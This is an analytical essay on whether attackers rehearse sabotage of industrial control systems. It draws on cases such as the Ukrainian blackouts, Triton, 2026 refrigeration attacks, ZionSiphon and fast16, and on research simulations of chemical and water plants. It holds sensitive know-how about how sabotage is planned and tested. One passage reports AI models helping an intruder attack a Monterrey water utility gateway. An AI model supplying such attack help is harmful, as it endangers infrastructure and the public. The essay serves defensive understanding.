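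This description fits Amesit-B less well. Its customer cared about physical effects, down to the vibration of a pump, even if scale models were a poor way of predicting damage to real equipment. Better predictions may not have been necessary, since it is obvious that trains are damaged when they collide and that a tank overflows if the inflow continues. The uncertainty about such crude effects is mostly whether protection systems or people would prevent them. On a real railway, for instance, interlocking normally prevents a switch from moving under a train. Woolf and Livingston list loss of protection and loss of safety among the software's effects, but the only safety device in their list of test criteria appears to be the barrier, presumably at a level crossing. If the model railway had no interlocking, it would have made the attack look easier than it would be on a real one.

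How much certainty attackers need about the physical damage also depends on their purpose. Mandiant concludes from Amesit and Krystal-2B that the customer highly valued the psychological impact of attacks on industrial systems. An attacker who wants to frighten the population of an occupied region can accept considerable uncertainty about which machines will be destroyed. Stuxnet's developers needed more certainty because they wanted centrifuges to fail in a way that looked like ordinary wear.

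Cary and Vallaots expect the recordings from Expedition Cloud to help automate attacks. Vallaots compares this to a chess computer, which tries different lines of play and picks the best. The comparison fits networks, where software can repeat an attack many times on a copy that behaves like the original. But an AI model can learn from the recordings only what the range contained. Like the AI agents that researchers test on cyber ranges, it could learn to find a route to a controller from traffic logs and operators' decisions, but it would not learn how a boiler responds to the controller's commands.

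## What recovered attack code and failed attacks reveal about testing

Leaked contracts show what a customer wanted to practise. Malware and incident reports from past attacks are indirect evidence of rehearsal, because they can show what the developers got right beforehand and what they overlooked.

If an attack works the first time on unfamiliar equipment at several sites, someone has probably tested it. Probably nobody tested the part that failed if an afternoon with the right device would have exposed the mistake. Both inferences can be wrong, because attackers are sometimes lucky and a careful rehearsal can mislead them if the replica differs from the target. Some attackers may also skip a test deliberately because they are in a hurry or have little to lose if the attack fails.

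### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They took over operators' computers and opened breakers with the operators' own software. They also replaced the firmware, or built-in software, of the converters that pass commands from the control room to substation equipment. The converters stopped working, so staff had to drive out and close breakers by hand.

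In 2016, Assante and Lee, whose description of such attacks includes a test stage, analysed the blackout with Tim Conway. They inferred that the attackers probably had converters of the same kind and tested the firmware on them first. This is plausible, because the firmware worked at several sites within one afternoon. But the attackers wanted the converters to fail, and ruining a device takes less precision than controlling it. One converter on a desk would have been enough to check that it accepted the firmware. The attackers had also been inside the companies' networks for months and could have learned a good deal there.

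The evidence from 2015 suggests that somebody checked whether the code ran on the device, which takes only a test bench with that one device. The attackers hardly needed a process model, since everyone in the industry knows what happens when a breaker opens. Their aim was apparently a blackout, and they left the heavy equipment intact.

A year later, on the night of 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer caused a second blackout, this time in Kyiv and the surrounding region. It lasted about an hour. McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero (2021), in *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems*, place the malware at the Pivnichna substation and link it to Sandworm, the Russian military unit that was also a customer of Vulkan. Industroyer was made up of interchangeable modules. Four sent commands, each in a different industrial protocol, and another erased data.

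Slowik, who worked at Dragos at the time, argued in 2019 that the attackers wanted to disable protection devices as well as cause a blackout, so that equipment would be exposed to damage while staff restored the power. Errors in how the malware communicated with the equipment prevented this. Other analysts can check those errors in the code, but the larger aim is inferred from what the malware's parts would have done together if they had worked.

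If Slowik is right, the attackers had not confirmed that their code worked on the protection devices, although testing it on just one would probably have shown that it didn't. It is surprising that a state would skip such an inexpensive test. Perhaps the developers ran out of time, or tested on equipment that differed from the substation's. Their superiors may also have asked only for an hour-long blackout in the capital, and nobody cared much about the rest. The training platform that Vulkan designed dates from 2018 to 2020, after this failure, but nothing in the published files connects the two.

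Industroyer read its settings from a separate file, and a successor, Industroyer2, contained the addresses and other details of a particular network, according to Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon*. Such details show that the attackers had studied their target, but they are weaker evidence of a rehearsal, because an attacker can copy a device's address correctly without ever sending anything to a similar device.

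### Triton

In August 2017, a plant in the Middle East shut down for no obvious reason. The owner investigated and found malware, later called Triton or Trisis, entering the safety system. It was the first publicly known malware aimed at safety controllers.

The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which have three processors that run the same program and compare results. The security company Midnight Blue writes that a check between the processors reportedly failed while the intruders were at work. Some controllers went into their safe state, and the process stopped. Investigators recovered tools for getting into the controllers but no code that would have caused physical damage.

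SecurityWeek's *Triton ICS Malware Developed Using Legitimate Code* reports that the security company FireEye found strong similarities between Triton and a file in Schneider's engineering software, which suggests that the malware's developers had the software and copied from it. How they got the hardware and software for their tests is unclear. They may have bought both or borrowed them from a government-owned utility, and they could have stolen the software from a company that used Schneider's controllers.

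This account assumes that the developers tested on real hardware. The copied code is good evidence that they had the software, but there is no comparable public evidence that they had a controller. They could have obtained one, since independent researchers later reconstructed the attack on a real controller. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) also lists a test, "likely off network in the adversary environment". However, that entry is part of a walk through the kill chain, which includes a test stage for every attack, so it is closer to an expectation than a finding.

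The developers evidently knew how to communicate with the controllers and load code into them, but they had not made sure that the code would run on the target's controllers without disturbing them. FireEye thought that reverse engineering had left gaps in the developers' understanding, which may have led to the trouble at the plant. Testing on a bench with the wrong configuration could have had the same result, as could a fault that appeared only occasionally. We therefore can't tell from the outcome whether the developers rehearsed imperfectly or not at all.

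Even less is known about whether the attackers understood the process. Dragos considered a shutdown the most likely use of such malware, because causing one requires far less knowledge of the plant than causing damage. To cause damage, an attacker would have to find a point where removing the safety system's protection leads to harm that no mechanical safeguard prevents. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn this through network espionage alone. But the attackers had also broken into the ordinary control system, and they tried several times to load particular logic instead of simply stopping the process. Midnight Blue takes this as a sign that they intended serious damage, though it calls the intent speculative.

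Experts cited by SecurityWeek believe the plant stopped while the attackers were testing how to cause physical damage. If so, they were using the target as their test bench. A live plant has perfect fidelity and an intruder doesn't have to pay to build it, but its owner can notice a mistake. This failure lost the attackers their access and gave investigators a copy of the malware, whereas a failed trial on a replica would have wasted some equipment and time.

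### Refrigeration plants in 2026

In May 2026, refrigeration engineers expecting a mechanical fault went to a food plant in Israel where the cold rooms were getting warmer. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that an intruder had tampered with the controllers of both of the plant's refrigeration systems. On the older system, the intruder had changed settings and protective limits, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the changes extended to the configuration and the valves. That system lost three compressors and much of its refrigerant, and repairs took days.

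The account comes from Profero, the security company that handled the incident. Profero found no malware on the controllers and blames Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a front directed by the Iranian state.

We know the compressors broke, but the attackers' expertise is inferred from that damage. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) credits the attackers with considerable understanding of how industrial refrigeration works and where its safety is weak. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that anyone can send a command to a controller, but that knowing what will ruin a compressor requires knowledge of refrigeration engineering.

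If they are right, the attacker knew what would break and may not have rehearsed the attack. Refrigeration is taught in textbooks and training courses, and compressor failures have a long record. An experienced technician has seen many of the failures that an outsider would need a test plant to discover. Nobody had comparable experience of destroying Iranian centrifuges, which is one reason Stuxnet's developers needed real machines.

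The attacker may also have been less expert than this suggests. Someone who changes many things at once has a fair chance of breaking something, and the changes to the older system apparently did no lasting damage. Perhaps the attacker only meant to spoil food and damaged the compressors without planning to. The newer system's relief valves opened as they should, but the compressors failed anyway because liquid refrigerant had reached them. A rehearsal that only checked whether the relief valves would open could have led an attacker to expect no damage.

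Attacks on shops required even less understanding. In October 2026, someone interfered with refrigeration controllers of several makes at roughly 700 French supermarkets, according to *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026). No group has claimed responsibility. Within a month, a second wave hit dozens of stores in at least seven European countries, according to *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026).

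This is close to what Langner predicted in 2013, a simple attack on many sites with standard equipment. The attackers had to check that their commands worked on the controllers, but they could have done that on a single controller or at the first shop. They didn't need to test the physical result, because food is known to spoil in a warm freezer. The losses were mainly food, so these attacks don't show that Langner's forecast also holds for destroying machinery.

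### A water tool that deleted itself

ZionSiphon is malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace published an analysis of it in April 2026. The malware checks whether it has reached a computer in Israel, but an error makes this check fail every time, so the malware always deletes itself.

Darktrace thought a working version could do real damage, according to Help Net Security. Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, disagrees. He writes in Dragos' *ZionSiphon* that the faulty check is only one of many problems. The code looks for files and programs that do not exist at such plants, and its industrial communication is unrealistic. He estimates that a serious version would take months of research and probably an intrusion into the target. Nozomi Networks adds that engineers size dosing pumps for normal operation, so a pump designed to add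 two parts per million of a chemical cannot suddenly add a thousand, whatever command it receives.

Wylie and Nozomi make the stronger argument, because a command that no plant computer would understand is harmless even if the malware sends it. The developers had not established whether the code runs on the device, which is the first thing a rehearsal would test. They may have run the malware and been misled by the result. It is supposed to delete itself on a computer outside Israel, so a developer who tried it there would have seen it behave exactly as a correct version would.

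The code's poor quality has several possible explanations. Its makers may have been in a hurry, since the first known sample appeared on 29 June 2025, five days after the end of the Twelve-Day War between Iran and Israel (The Hacker News, 2026). Kaspersky ICS CERT attributes the recovery of such an unfinished version to extreme carelessness and immaturity. Nozomi suspects it was a mock-up or proof of concept that was never meant for use. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) considers whether it was a prototype, a misconfigured weapon or psychological warfare, the last because the program contains political messages, including one about poisoning the people of Tel Aviv and Haifa. If its makers wanted analysts to find it and newspapers to write about it, the code served that purpose despite being untested.

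Wylie believes an AI language model wrote much of ZionSiphon, because the file and program names look like a model's guesses. That would make it an early example of AI generating industrial plant terms without information about any actual plant. But the sample dates from mid-2025 at the latest, and AI models have improved so much since then that its mistakes are poor evidence of what a current model could write.

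An intruder used AI more capably in Mexico, where Claude and GPT-4.1 assisted attacks on nine government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. At the water utility in Monterrey, Claude identified a gateway to the industrial network as a valuable target and, when told to attack it, produced a password-guessing attack, which failed. Recognising a gateway on a network map is useful to an intruder, but causing damage also requires knowledge of the plant's pumps, pressures and protection. Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever saw the equipment behind the gateway. Help Net Security regards this case as the point where the gap in attackers' knowledge starts to close, which seems premature as far as damage is concerned.

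### When the target is itself a simulation

Fast16 is malware whose core components date from 2005, about five years before Stuxnet was discovered. Researchers at SentinelLabs did not describe it until 2026. It spreads through Windows networks and falsifies the results of engineering simulations, but does not tamper with machinery.

Symantec's *Fast16* confirms that the fast16 malware's targets included LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, programs engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulated detonations, and only when a material reached a density that uranium attains in an imploding bomb. It then replaced the program's real output with false data, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*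 notes that fast16 also spread to neighbouring computers, so an engineer who repeated the calculation on one of them would have got the same wrong answer.

An attack of this kind targets a software model, so a second copy of the software is a full replica. It does the same calculations, it doesn't wear out, and developers can restart it after every failed trial. They can test whether their code runs and how it changes the results, and they can connect two computers to check that both give the same false answer. These tests avoid the difference between a model and the real process, which limits every other simulation discussed here.

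The developers almost certainly had such copies. Fast16 recognises its targets by patterns in the program code, and The Hacker News (2026) reports 101 rules in nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the software. Such rules would be very hard to write without those versions. No record of a test has surfaced, but it would have been odd for developers who had the programs not to run the altered versions, especially since a crash could have alerted the engineers.

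An independent analyst showed that an outsider could easily start to build this test bench, even two decades later. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, published on the site Reversemode within days of the discovery, describes how the analyst found a version of LS-DYNA from around 2005 and checked it against SentinelLabs' detection rules, several of which matched. But the analyst could not tell which physical process the malware was meant to falsify and guessed that it involved the strength of materials. Symantec later identified the process as nuclear detonation.

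Even with a perfect copy of the program, the attackers needed to know what their victims were simulating and to understand enough weapons physics to choose false results that experts would believe. They could not learn from the copy how those experts would react, just as tests on a spare centrifuge could not show how the staff at Natanz would behave.

It is uncertain whether fast16 worked. Symantec takes the many software versions it supported as a sign of a long operation that kept up with the target's updates, and Kaspersky ICS CERT also thinks the malware was used in practice. But developers who didn't know which version their target had might have prepared for all of them. SecurityWeek reports evidence that Iran used LS-DYNA in its nuclear weapons work and that the United States may have written the malware, but neither point establishes that a false result misled anyone.

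### Which attacks come to light

Triton was discovered because it went wrong. Fast16 remained unknown to the public for about twenty years, and nobody knows how many successful operations are still hidden. Investigators therefore work with a biased sample, and the bias can be large.

Suppose attackers carry out 20 attacks and test half of them properly. Eight of the ten untested attacks go wrong in a way that leads to an investigation, but only two of the tested ones do. Investigators then have ten cases, eight of them untested, and might conclude that attackers skip testing in four out of five attacks, when they actually skip it in half. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

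Public malware collections add to the bias. Wylie says Dragos analysts regularly find industrial attack tools there, and that many of them do not work. Some may never have been part of an attack. In late 2015, FireEye found malware called Irongate on VirusTotal, a website that checks files for viruses, where two unknown people had uploaded it a year earlier. It affected simulated Siemens control systems, according to Fortune (2016). It could be an attacker's practice piece or a researcher's demonstration, and the file alone isn't enough to tell which. Anyone who counts such samples as failed attacks will underestimate how well serious attackers prepare.

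The bias is smaller when the effects are impossible to overlook. The Ukrainian blackouts would have led to investigations however well the attackers had tested. Unit 42's *FrostyGoop's Zoom-In* describes malware from another successful attack, which disrupted heating in more than 600 Ukrainian apartment buildings in early 2024. The food plant case is similar, but the attackers left no malware on the controllers, so a survey of malware alone would miss it.

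Even a visible success can stay out of the public record for months. On 29 December 2025, an attack shut down a steam turbine at a Polish heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed it the following August. CERT Polska's January report on related attacks had omitted this one because the analysis took more than three months. A survey of attacks conducted in spring 2026 would have missed it.

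Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known malware samples that could threaten industrial control systems, according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*. That is too few to estimate how often attackers rehearse, and each omission matters in so small a set. The known cases also differ so much in aim and target that an average would mean little.

Two kinds of attack are missing from this evidence almost by definition. One is sabotage that an owner mistook for ordinary wear, as Stuxnet's developers apparently intended. The other is an attack that somebody abandoned after a rehearsal in which the equipment survived or the protection system stopped the attack in time. The rehearsal served its purpose, but it left no victim to call in an investigator.

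## Attack studies on simulated and laboratory plants

Security researchers publish studies of attacks on their own test plants, which are either software simulations or small working plants in a laboratory. The researchers often include what went wrong, whereas attackers who give up after a bad rehearsal have no reason to tell anyone.

A physical test plant is expensive. Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015) point out in *Rocking the pocket book* that it also needs specialised staff and official permission for potentially unsafe experiments, and that its owners have to rebuild it whenever an experiment succeeds in breaking something.

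### The Tennessee Eastman plant

Much of this research uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a fictional chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as an exercise for control engineers. The plant is a modified version of a real process and turns four gases into two liquid products. It has five main units and 41 measurements. Downs and Vogel did not identify the chemicals, and they left others to design the control loops.

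Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, gave the simulated plant's controllers false readings from one sensor at a time. The false values were moderate, within the range the sensor would show during a severe but natural disturbance. In 24 of the 32 cases they list, the plant shut itself down, after between about 20 minutes and eight hours. In the other eight, the process became less steady or more expensive to run.

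The simulation was most useful for revealing how parts of the plant affect one another. Falsifying the sensor most obviously connected to one danger took eight hours to cause a shutdown, while falsifying a different sensor caused the same kind of shutdown in about 20 minutes. The effect also depended on timing. When Krotofil and Cárdenas froze a single reading for ten hours, starting at random moments, the result ranged from a negligible disturbance to a shutdown, and they concluded that the consequences were not always predictable. Someone who tried this on a real plant would see one outcome without knowing how typical it was, but the user of a simulation can restart it and repeat the test.

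The original model generated identical disturbances in every run, so a hundred runs gave no more information than one. Krotofil and colleagues later changed the code so that the disturbances varied between runs.

The simulated plant is probably easier to shut down than a real one. Many plants have override controls, which take over a valve when the process nears a limit, but the version Krotofil and Cárdenas used had none. As a result, losing a single feed, one of the faults Downs and Vogel built into the exercise, shut it down in less than eight hours. Other engineers' control schemes for the same plant include overrides and might prevent some of the 24 shutdowns.

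The simulation also stops when the reactor reaches its safety limits and shuts down, so it doesn't calculate what would break beyond them. The ready-made Modelica tank similarly stops with an error when the water reaches the rim. Krotofil and Cárdenas write that the reactor could explode if an attacker also disabled the safety system, but this is their judgement about real reactors, not a simulation result.

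### Two models of one plant

Huang and colleagues had earlier examined attacks on a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process. Krotofil and Cárdenas used the full version and reported that their results "do not coincide closely" with the earlier ones. They attribute this to the full model being highly non-linear, while the simplified one is only moderately so, and to the models' different control strategies.

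In a linear process, doubling a change in the input doubles the change in the output. The open water tank is not linear. At an inflow of 10 litres a second it settles at 1 m, and near that level each extra litre a second adds about 0.2 m. At 20 litres a second it settles at 4 m, whereas a linear estimate based on that rate gives 3 m. The linear estimate is accurate for small changes around 1 m, but not for the large ones an attacker usually needs to cause damage.

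The second reason is that plants with different control loops respond differently to the same false reading, which would matter even if both models had the physics right. Engineers have a good deal of freedom in designing control loops. Krotofil and colleagues remark that ten chemical engineers asked to build a talcum powder plant might build ten very different ones, with different pumps, pipes, holding tanks and control loops. An attacker who has the correct chemistry but guesses the control scheme could still be wrong about how the plant will respond.

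Krotofil and Cárdenas don't say how far apart the two sets of results were, or how much each reason contributed to the difference. The comparison was also not quite like for like, since they added milder attacks and looked more closely at timing. They compared neither model with a real plant, so we don't know whether the full model is right. Still, the disagreement shows that the choice of model can change the outcome of a simulated attack, and someone who had only the simplified model would have had no warning of this.

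### Trial and error on a vinyl acetate plant

In 1997 Luyben and Tyréus published details of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints, adhesives and coatings. The plant is realistic but not a copy of any actual factory. It uses known chemicals and reactions, and its data come from the open literature to protect companies' trade secrets. The software version that Krotofil and colleagues adapted tracks 246 internal variables, compared with 50 in the Tennessee Eastman model.

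The team wanted to find out what it would take to reduce the plant's output for a long time without setting off alarms. They succeeded in the simulation, where the most effective changes cost the plant more than $10,000 worth of product in a single run. *Security of Cyber Physical Systems* (Krotofil, 2023), a doctoral thesis that returns to the study, reports that the whole project took almost a year and a half. That includes the time spent learning the process, so a second study of the same plant would presumably go faster.

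The team originally meant to ruin the catalyst, an expensive material that speeds up the reaction and that excessive heat can destroy, rather than reduce output. They failed because conditions in the next piece of equipment became unsafe, and the plant shut down before the reactor had been hot for long enough. This was the only study of a simulated or laboratory plant considered here that set out to ruin a component, and it failed even in software. It still shows how simulation can help an attacker, because on a real plant the shutdown could have led to an investigation, as happened with Triton.

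Much of the remaining work was trial and error. The researchers changed one valve position at a time, noted which measurements moved, and recorded the results in a "gigantic excel sheet". They discovered that one valve controlled the pressure in a different part of the plant from the one given in the documentation. Someone who planned an attack on a real factory from the documents alone would have repeated the error.

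Some control loops became unstable when the team disturbed them, and the software then produced physically impossible results. Such runs are hard to interpret because a real plant might also have become unstable, or the equations might have stopped being valid. The team had also corrected several errors in the code and altered the control scheme to make the process more stable, so the simulated plant's robustness depended partly on the attackers' own changes.

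The simulation also gave its users information that the plant's own instruments would not have provided. To compare attacks, the team needed to know how much vinyl acetate the reactor was making, but the plant had no instrument to analyse what left the reactor. The temperature there showed whether output had risen or fallen, but not by how much. The exact amount could be measured only at the far end of the plant, hours later. The researchers instead read the reactor's internal variables in the model's code. They checked the result against the amount of finished product, and the two values for the lost output, about $11,470 and $11,483, agreed to within roughly 0.1 percent.

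An intruder in a real plant has no such code to read, so for this purpose a model can be better than access to the target, if it represents the target accurately. Both figures came from the same model, so their agreement shows only that the researchers had interpreted the code correctly, not that the model is accurate.

In the thesis, Krotofil argues that documents and control logic don't show how a process responds over time, and that an attacker has to measure this on the live process, where defenders might notice. The vinyl acetate study supports the first claim, since the team had the documents and still needed months of experiments. But the team experimented on a model, so the study can't settle whether an attacker needs access to the live process. Whether a better model could replace measurements on the plant depends on how well industrial simulators predict real equipment and what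 recorded data can add.

Krotofil and colleagues note that crews repair and improve a real factory all year round, and warn that it is easy to think of a process as static when working with a model. They add that an attacker may never be able to test an attack fully before using it.

One product of this research did carry over to industry. The thesis reports that the security company Kaspersky used the Tennessee Eastman model to test a system that detects abnormal process data, and later installed it successfully at TANECO, a Russian oil refinery. This is encouraging for defenders who develop methods on simulated plants. But a detection method can work at a refinery that behaves nothing like the model, as long as it can learn what is normal there. A prediction that a particular vessel will overheat in 20 minutes is reliable only if the model behaves like the real plant.

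### What an intruder can learn about a test plant

In both chemical simulations, the researchers could see every variable. Green and colleagues took the more realistic position of an intruder who has to learn about a plant from records. Their test plant was small, and they planned a simple attack, to flood one of two water tanks.

Even this required several kinds of records. A controller's program contains the rules for switching its outputs, but without the engineers' labels and comments it is very hard to tell which output controls a pump and which controls a valve. Operator screens show the process, but only the parts operators need to see. Engineering drawings include mechanical parts that may not appear in any program, such as the plant's check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. One tank also had a second level sensor that reported to remote operators by a separate route,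 so an intruder who studied only the main controller would not have known about it.

By combining the records, Green and colleagues learned enough to plan the flood in detail, so a patient intruder could evidently understand a plant of this size almost completely. But the researchers were working on their own testbed and knew what to look for, and they don't report how long an outsider would have needed. They also mostly had to establish which sensor feeds which device and which command moves which part, and the physics was trivial. At a chemical plant, an intruder who had worked out these connections would still face the questions about physics that took Krotofil's team so long.

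Green and colleagues think an attacker could use the same techniques at each new facility but would otherwise have to start again, because even two similar waterworks differ in scale, equipment, age and settings. Their view is more reassuring than Langner's argument that standardised control systems make knowledge of one plant useful at others.

Some of the same researchers have since moved closer to Langner's view. According to Krotofil's summary, *PCaaD* (2021), by Green, Krotofil and others, showed that software could in principle select its own targets in arbitrary industrial processes, because controller programs reuse so many standard functions. This weakens the claim that attackers must study each plant individually, at least where programmers have used the standard functions. The finding is less relevant to causing damage, because a standard pump function contains no information about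 the pipe behind the pump.

### Predictions checked on working water plants

A model's predictions are more credible if someone has tested them on real equipment. Chen, Poskitt and colleagues (2019) did this at two laboratory plants in *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences*, to generate test cases for defences. SWaT, a working six-stage water treatment plant with 42 sensors and actuators, produces five gallons (19 litres) of drinking water a minute, roughly the flow of a garden hose. WADI is a scaled-down city water network that supplies six consumer tanks.

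The researchers trained machine-learning models on logs from both plants instead of writing equations. The plants' data historians had recorded every sensor and actuator once a second during normal operation, for seven days at SWaT and 14 days at WADI. The researchers trained the models on four days of the SWaT logs and six days of the WADI logs, and tested them on the rest. Each model predicted the next readings from the current readings and a proposed set of pump and valve positions. The predictions were accurate 94 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the plant and the method, with a tolerance of 5 percent.

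These accuracy figures are weak evidence that a model can predict an overflow, because most of the predictions were for only one second ahead. If the open tank stands at 4 m and the inflow increases by a litre a second, the level rises by half a millimetre in the first second. A model that always predicted no change would stay within 5 percent of the true level for about nine minutes.

The trials on the real plants are better evidence. Chen and colleagues chose a reading and a direction to push it, such as raising a tank level too high. A program then searched for the pump and valve positions that, according to the model, would bring the reading closest to its unsafe range, and applied them to the plant. They allowed 20 minutes for each attempt and generally repeated it ten times.

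| Target | Unsafe states tried | Reached with a model | Reached with random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, pressure or one consumer's supply | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Tank too full or too empty | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 27 | 9 |

For comparison, the researchers also applied random settings without consulting a model (last column). A third of the states reached with the models were evidently easy enough to reach without prediction. For most of the others, almost any reasonable model would have worked, since the two learning methods performed about equally well. The choice of search method mattered mainly for the more delicate task of cutting off one consumer without affecting the rest.

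All five misses involved tank levels. Flows usually crossed their limits within about 20 seconds, whereas the successful attempts on tanks took between five and 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the logs contained too little relevant behaviour for the models to learn from. This is plausible, but the plant's physical limits may also have played a part. An attack written by experts failed to empty one of the same tanks within 20 minutes, so perhaps no combination of pumps and valves could have emptied it in that time.

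The 32 targets also leave out some quantities that would have been harder. Both plants take in clean tap water, so measurements such as acidity barely changed, and the researchers excluded them. An attacker might care most about these measurements at a real treatment works, where water quality varies and chemical dosing matters.

With all its checks switched on, SWaT's own monitoring system detected every attempt before or when the plant reached an unsafe state. It missed two attempts when only one of its two groups of checks was active. Only this part of the study directly addresses whether protection would intervene, and it concerns a single system that researchers had built for this plant.

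### How much the real plant helped

The SWaT experiment differed from a rehearsal because the program received fresh readings from the plant throughout an attempt. If the chosen reading stopped moving in the right direction, the program searched again from the plant's current state, so it could work with a mediocre model. An attacker who rehearses on a model beforehand has no live readings to correct the model's errors. The model has to predict the whole course of the attack, and small errors can add up over many minutes.

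The experiment also did not test for damage. "Unsafe" meant that a reading had left the manufacturer's specified range, and the researchers stopped the attempt as soon as that happened. A tank may overflow when its level is too high, or a pipe may burst under high pressure, but the experiment stopped before either could be observed. Stopping early was sensible in an expensive laboratory, but it leaves open how far outside the safe range a reading must go before damage occurs. That margin could be quite different at a full-size plant, because the pumps, pipes and stresses are different.

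Chen and colleagues doubt that their results will scale up, and they note that this is hard to check because cities keep the details of their plants confidential. The chemical simulations represent plants of industrial size, with complicated interactions that a pair of water tanks lacks, but there are no measurements from a real plant to check them against. If the Tennessee Eastman model is wrong about how quickly pressure rises, running it again will not reveal the error. By contrast, Chen and colleagues could check their trained models against the water plants, and this may have shown that the models were wrong about five tank levels.

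None of these studies recorded a model's prediction for an entire attack and then tried the attack once on the real plant without corrections, which would be a closer test of rehearsal by simulation. SWaT would be a suitable place for this, and the slow tank levels would be a harder test than the flows. But even a perfect prediction there would cover only the level in a small tank, not what breaks a compressor or a turbine.

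## How well generic and vendor models predict real equipment

Power engineers can test their models against grid failures too large to stage in a laboratory. Recorders capture these failures second by second, and engineers can simulate the same faults in the model they were already using. When they did this after a 1996 blackout in western North America, the model did not reproduce the blackout.

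The models in such tests are largely ready-made. A generic model describes a typical machine or plant, such as a steam turbine or solar farm, and the user enters its size and a few other numbers. A vendor model comes from the maker of the equipment or of the simulation software. Neither requires recordings from a particular site, so an attacker could use one without collecting data at the target.

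### Inside a ready-made model

The equation for the open water tank, A dh/dt = q − c√h, starts from conservation of water, which holds for every tank. Water that flows in and doesn't flow out raises the level. The term c√h is an equipment curve, which gives the outflow at each level. Makers of pumps, valves and turbines supply similar curves for their products, normally for new equipment. A model of a whole plant also needs control settings, such as how strongly a controller reacts when a level is too high. The software typically fills in defaults for settings the user doesn't know.

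Equipment curves change with age. Suppose scale narrows the tank's drain by a tenth, so that c falls from 0.01 to 0.009. At the usual inflow of 20 litres a second, the tank now settles at 4.94 m instead of 4 m, only 6 cm below the rim. A prediction based on the original curve would be almost a metre too low. A replacement pump or a retuned controller can cause similar errors, and the maker's model will include neither.

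Models often omit local protection altogether. As before, the equation leaves out the rim at 5 m and predicts a level of 6.25 m if the inflow to the clean tank rises by 25 percent. Suppose the owner has fitted a float switch that stops the inflow pump at 4.5 m. The water reaches the switch in just under four minutes, the pump stops, and the tank drains. The equation still predicts a rising level, so it gets the direction wrong as well as the amount. One more line of code would fix this, but only someone who knew about the switch and its height could write it.

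The equation also omits the strength of the tank's walls. Simulations of flow and pressure usually don't cover material failure, which is modeled in separate programs such as LS-DYNA, one of the targets of the fast16 malware. Those programs require the wall's thickness and the metal's condition as inputs. Corrosion and old cracks can differ between two vessels built from the same drawing.

### Models for design, training and planning

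What a model leaves out depends on its purpose. Designers use models to choose pipes and machines, and many of their calculations describe only a steady state, in which nothing changes over time. Such a model can accurately predict how much steam a plant needs without describing what happens in the minute after a pump stops.

A training simulator runs in real time behind a copy of the operators' screens. Of these models, it is the closest in form to a rehearsal, because people can respond to a fault as it happens. Its builders concentrate on start-ups, shutdowns and the faults that trainees should recognise. They need the right alarms to appear in a believable order, but have little reason to calculate whether a bearing would have survived. Some operators never use a simulator. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula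 incident investigation* (2026) that Europe has no collective requirement for grid operators to train on one.

Grid planners use models to check whether a whole network stays stable when it loses a line or a power station. These models cover so many generators that they must represent each one simply, and a single imaginary machine may stand for an entire wind farm. An independent review of the British grid operator's risk assessment, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, warns that the assessment's simplified model may overlook local issues that affect protection schemes and small generators.

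Engineers also disagree about when a generic model is good enough. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of North American grids, showed an industry workshop a table that lists generic models as acceptable for only one of four kinds of study and detailed vendor models as acceptable for all four.

### The blackout of August 1996

On 10 August 1996, a hot day, a heavily loaded power line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Five minutes later, after more lines had failed, 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to disconnect one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power began swinging between the north and south of the grid about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the lines to California disconnected. The western grid broke into four pieces, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

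In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the outage for the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the region's transmission network. They first used the standard database that utilities relied on for planning, and entered the failures in the order they had occurred. In the simulation, the swings died away and voltages recovered. A large direct-current line to Los Angeles carried constant power, though power on the real line had swung too. After the McNary generators dropped out, the simulated frequency dipped by only 60 percent of the recorded amount.

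The team then changed five parts of the model:

- It replaced a simplified version of the direct-current line and its controls with a detailed one.
- It added the automatic system that raises output at certain dams after a shortfall.
- It switched off the speed controls of large steam turbines, because boilers can take minutes to deliver more steam and the database had assumed faster help.
- It added the voltage controls of hydroelectric plants on the lower Columbia River.
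- It represented part of the demand as electric motors, since air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running that day.

Four of the five changes concerned controls or how plants were operating, the fifth concerned what customers had switched on, and none corrected a law of physics.

The revised model came close to the recordings. The table compares the swings at three stages. Damping describes how quickly swings die away. At zero damping they continue unchanged, and below zero they grow.

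| Stage | Recorded | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After the dams raised output | 0.242 Hz, damping −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, damping −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, damping −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, damping −6.35% |

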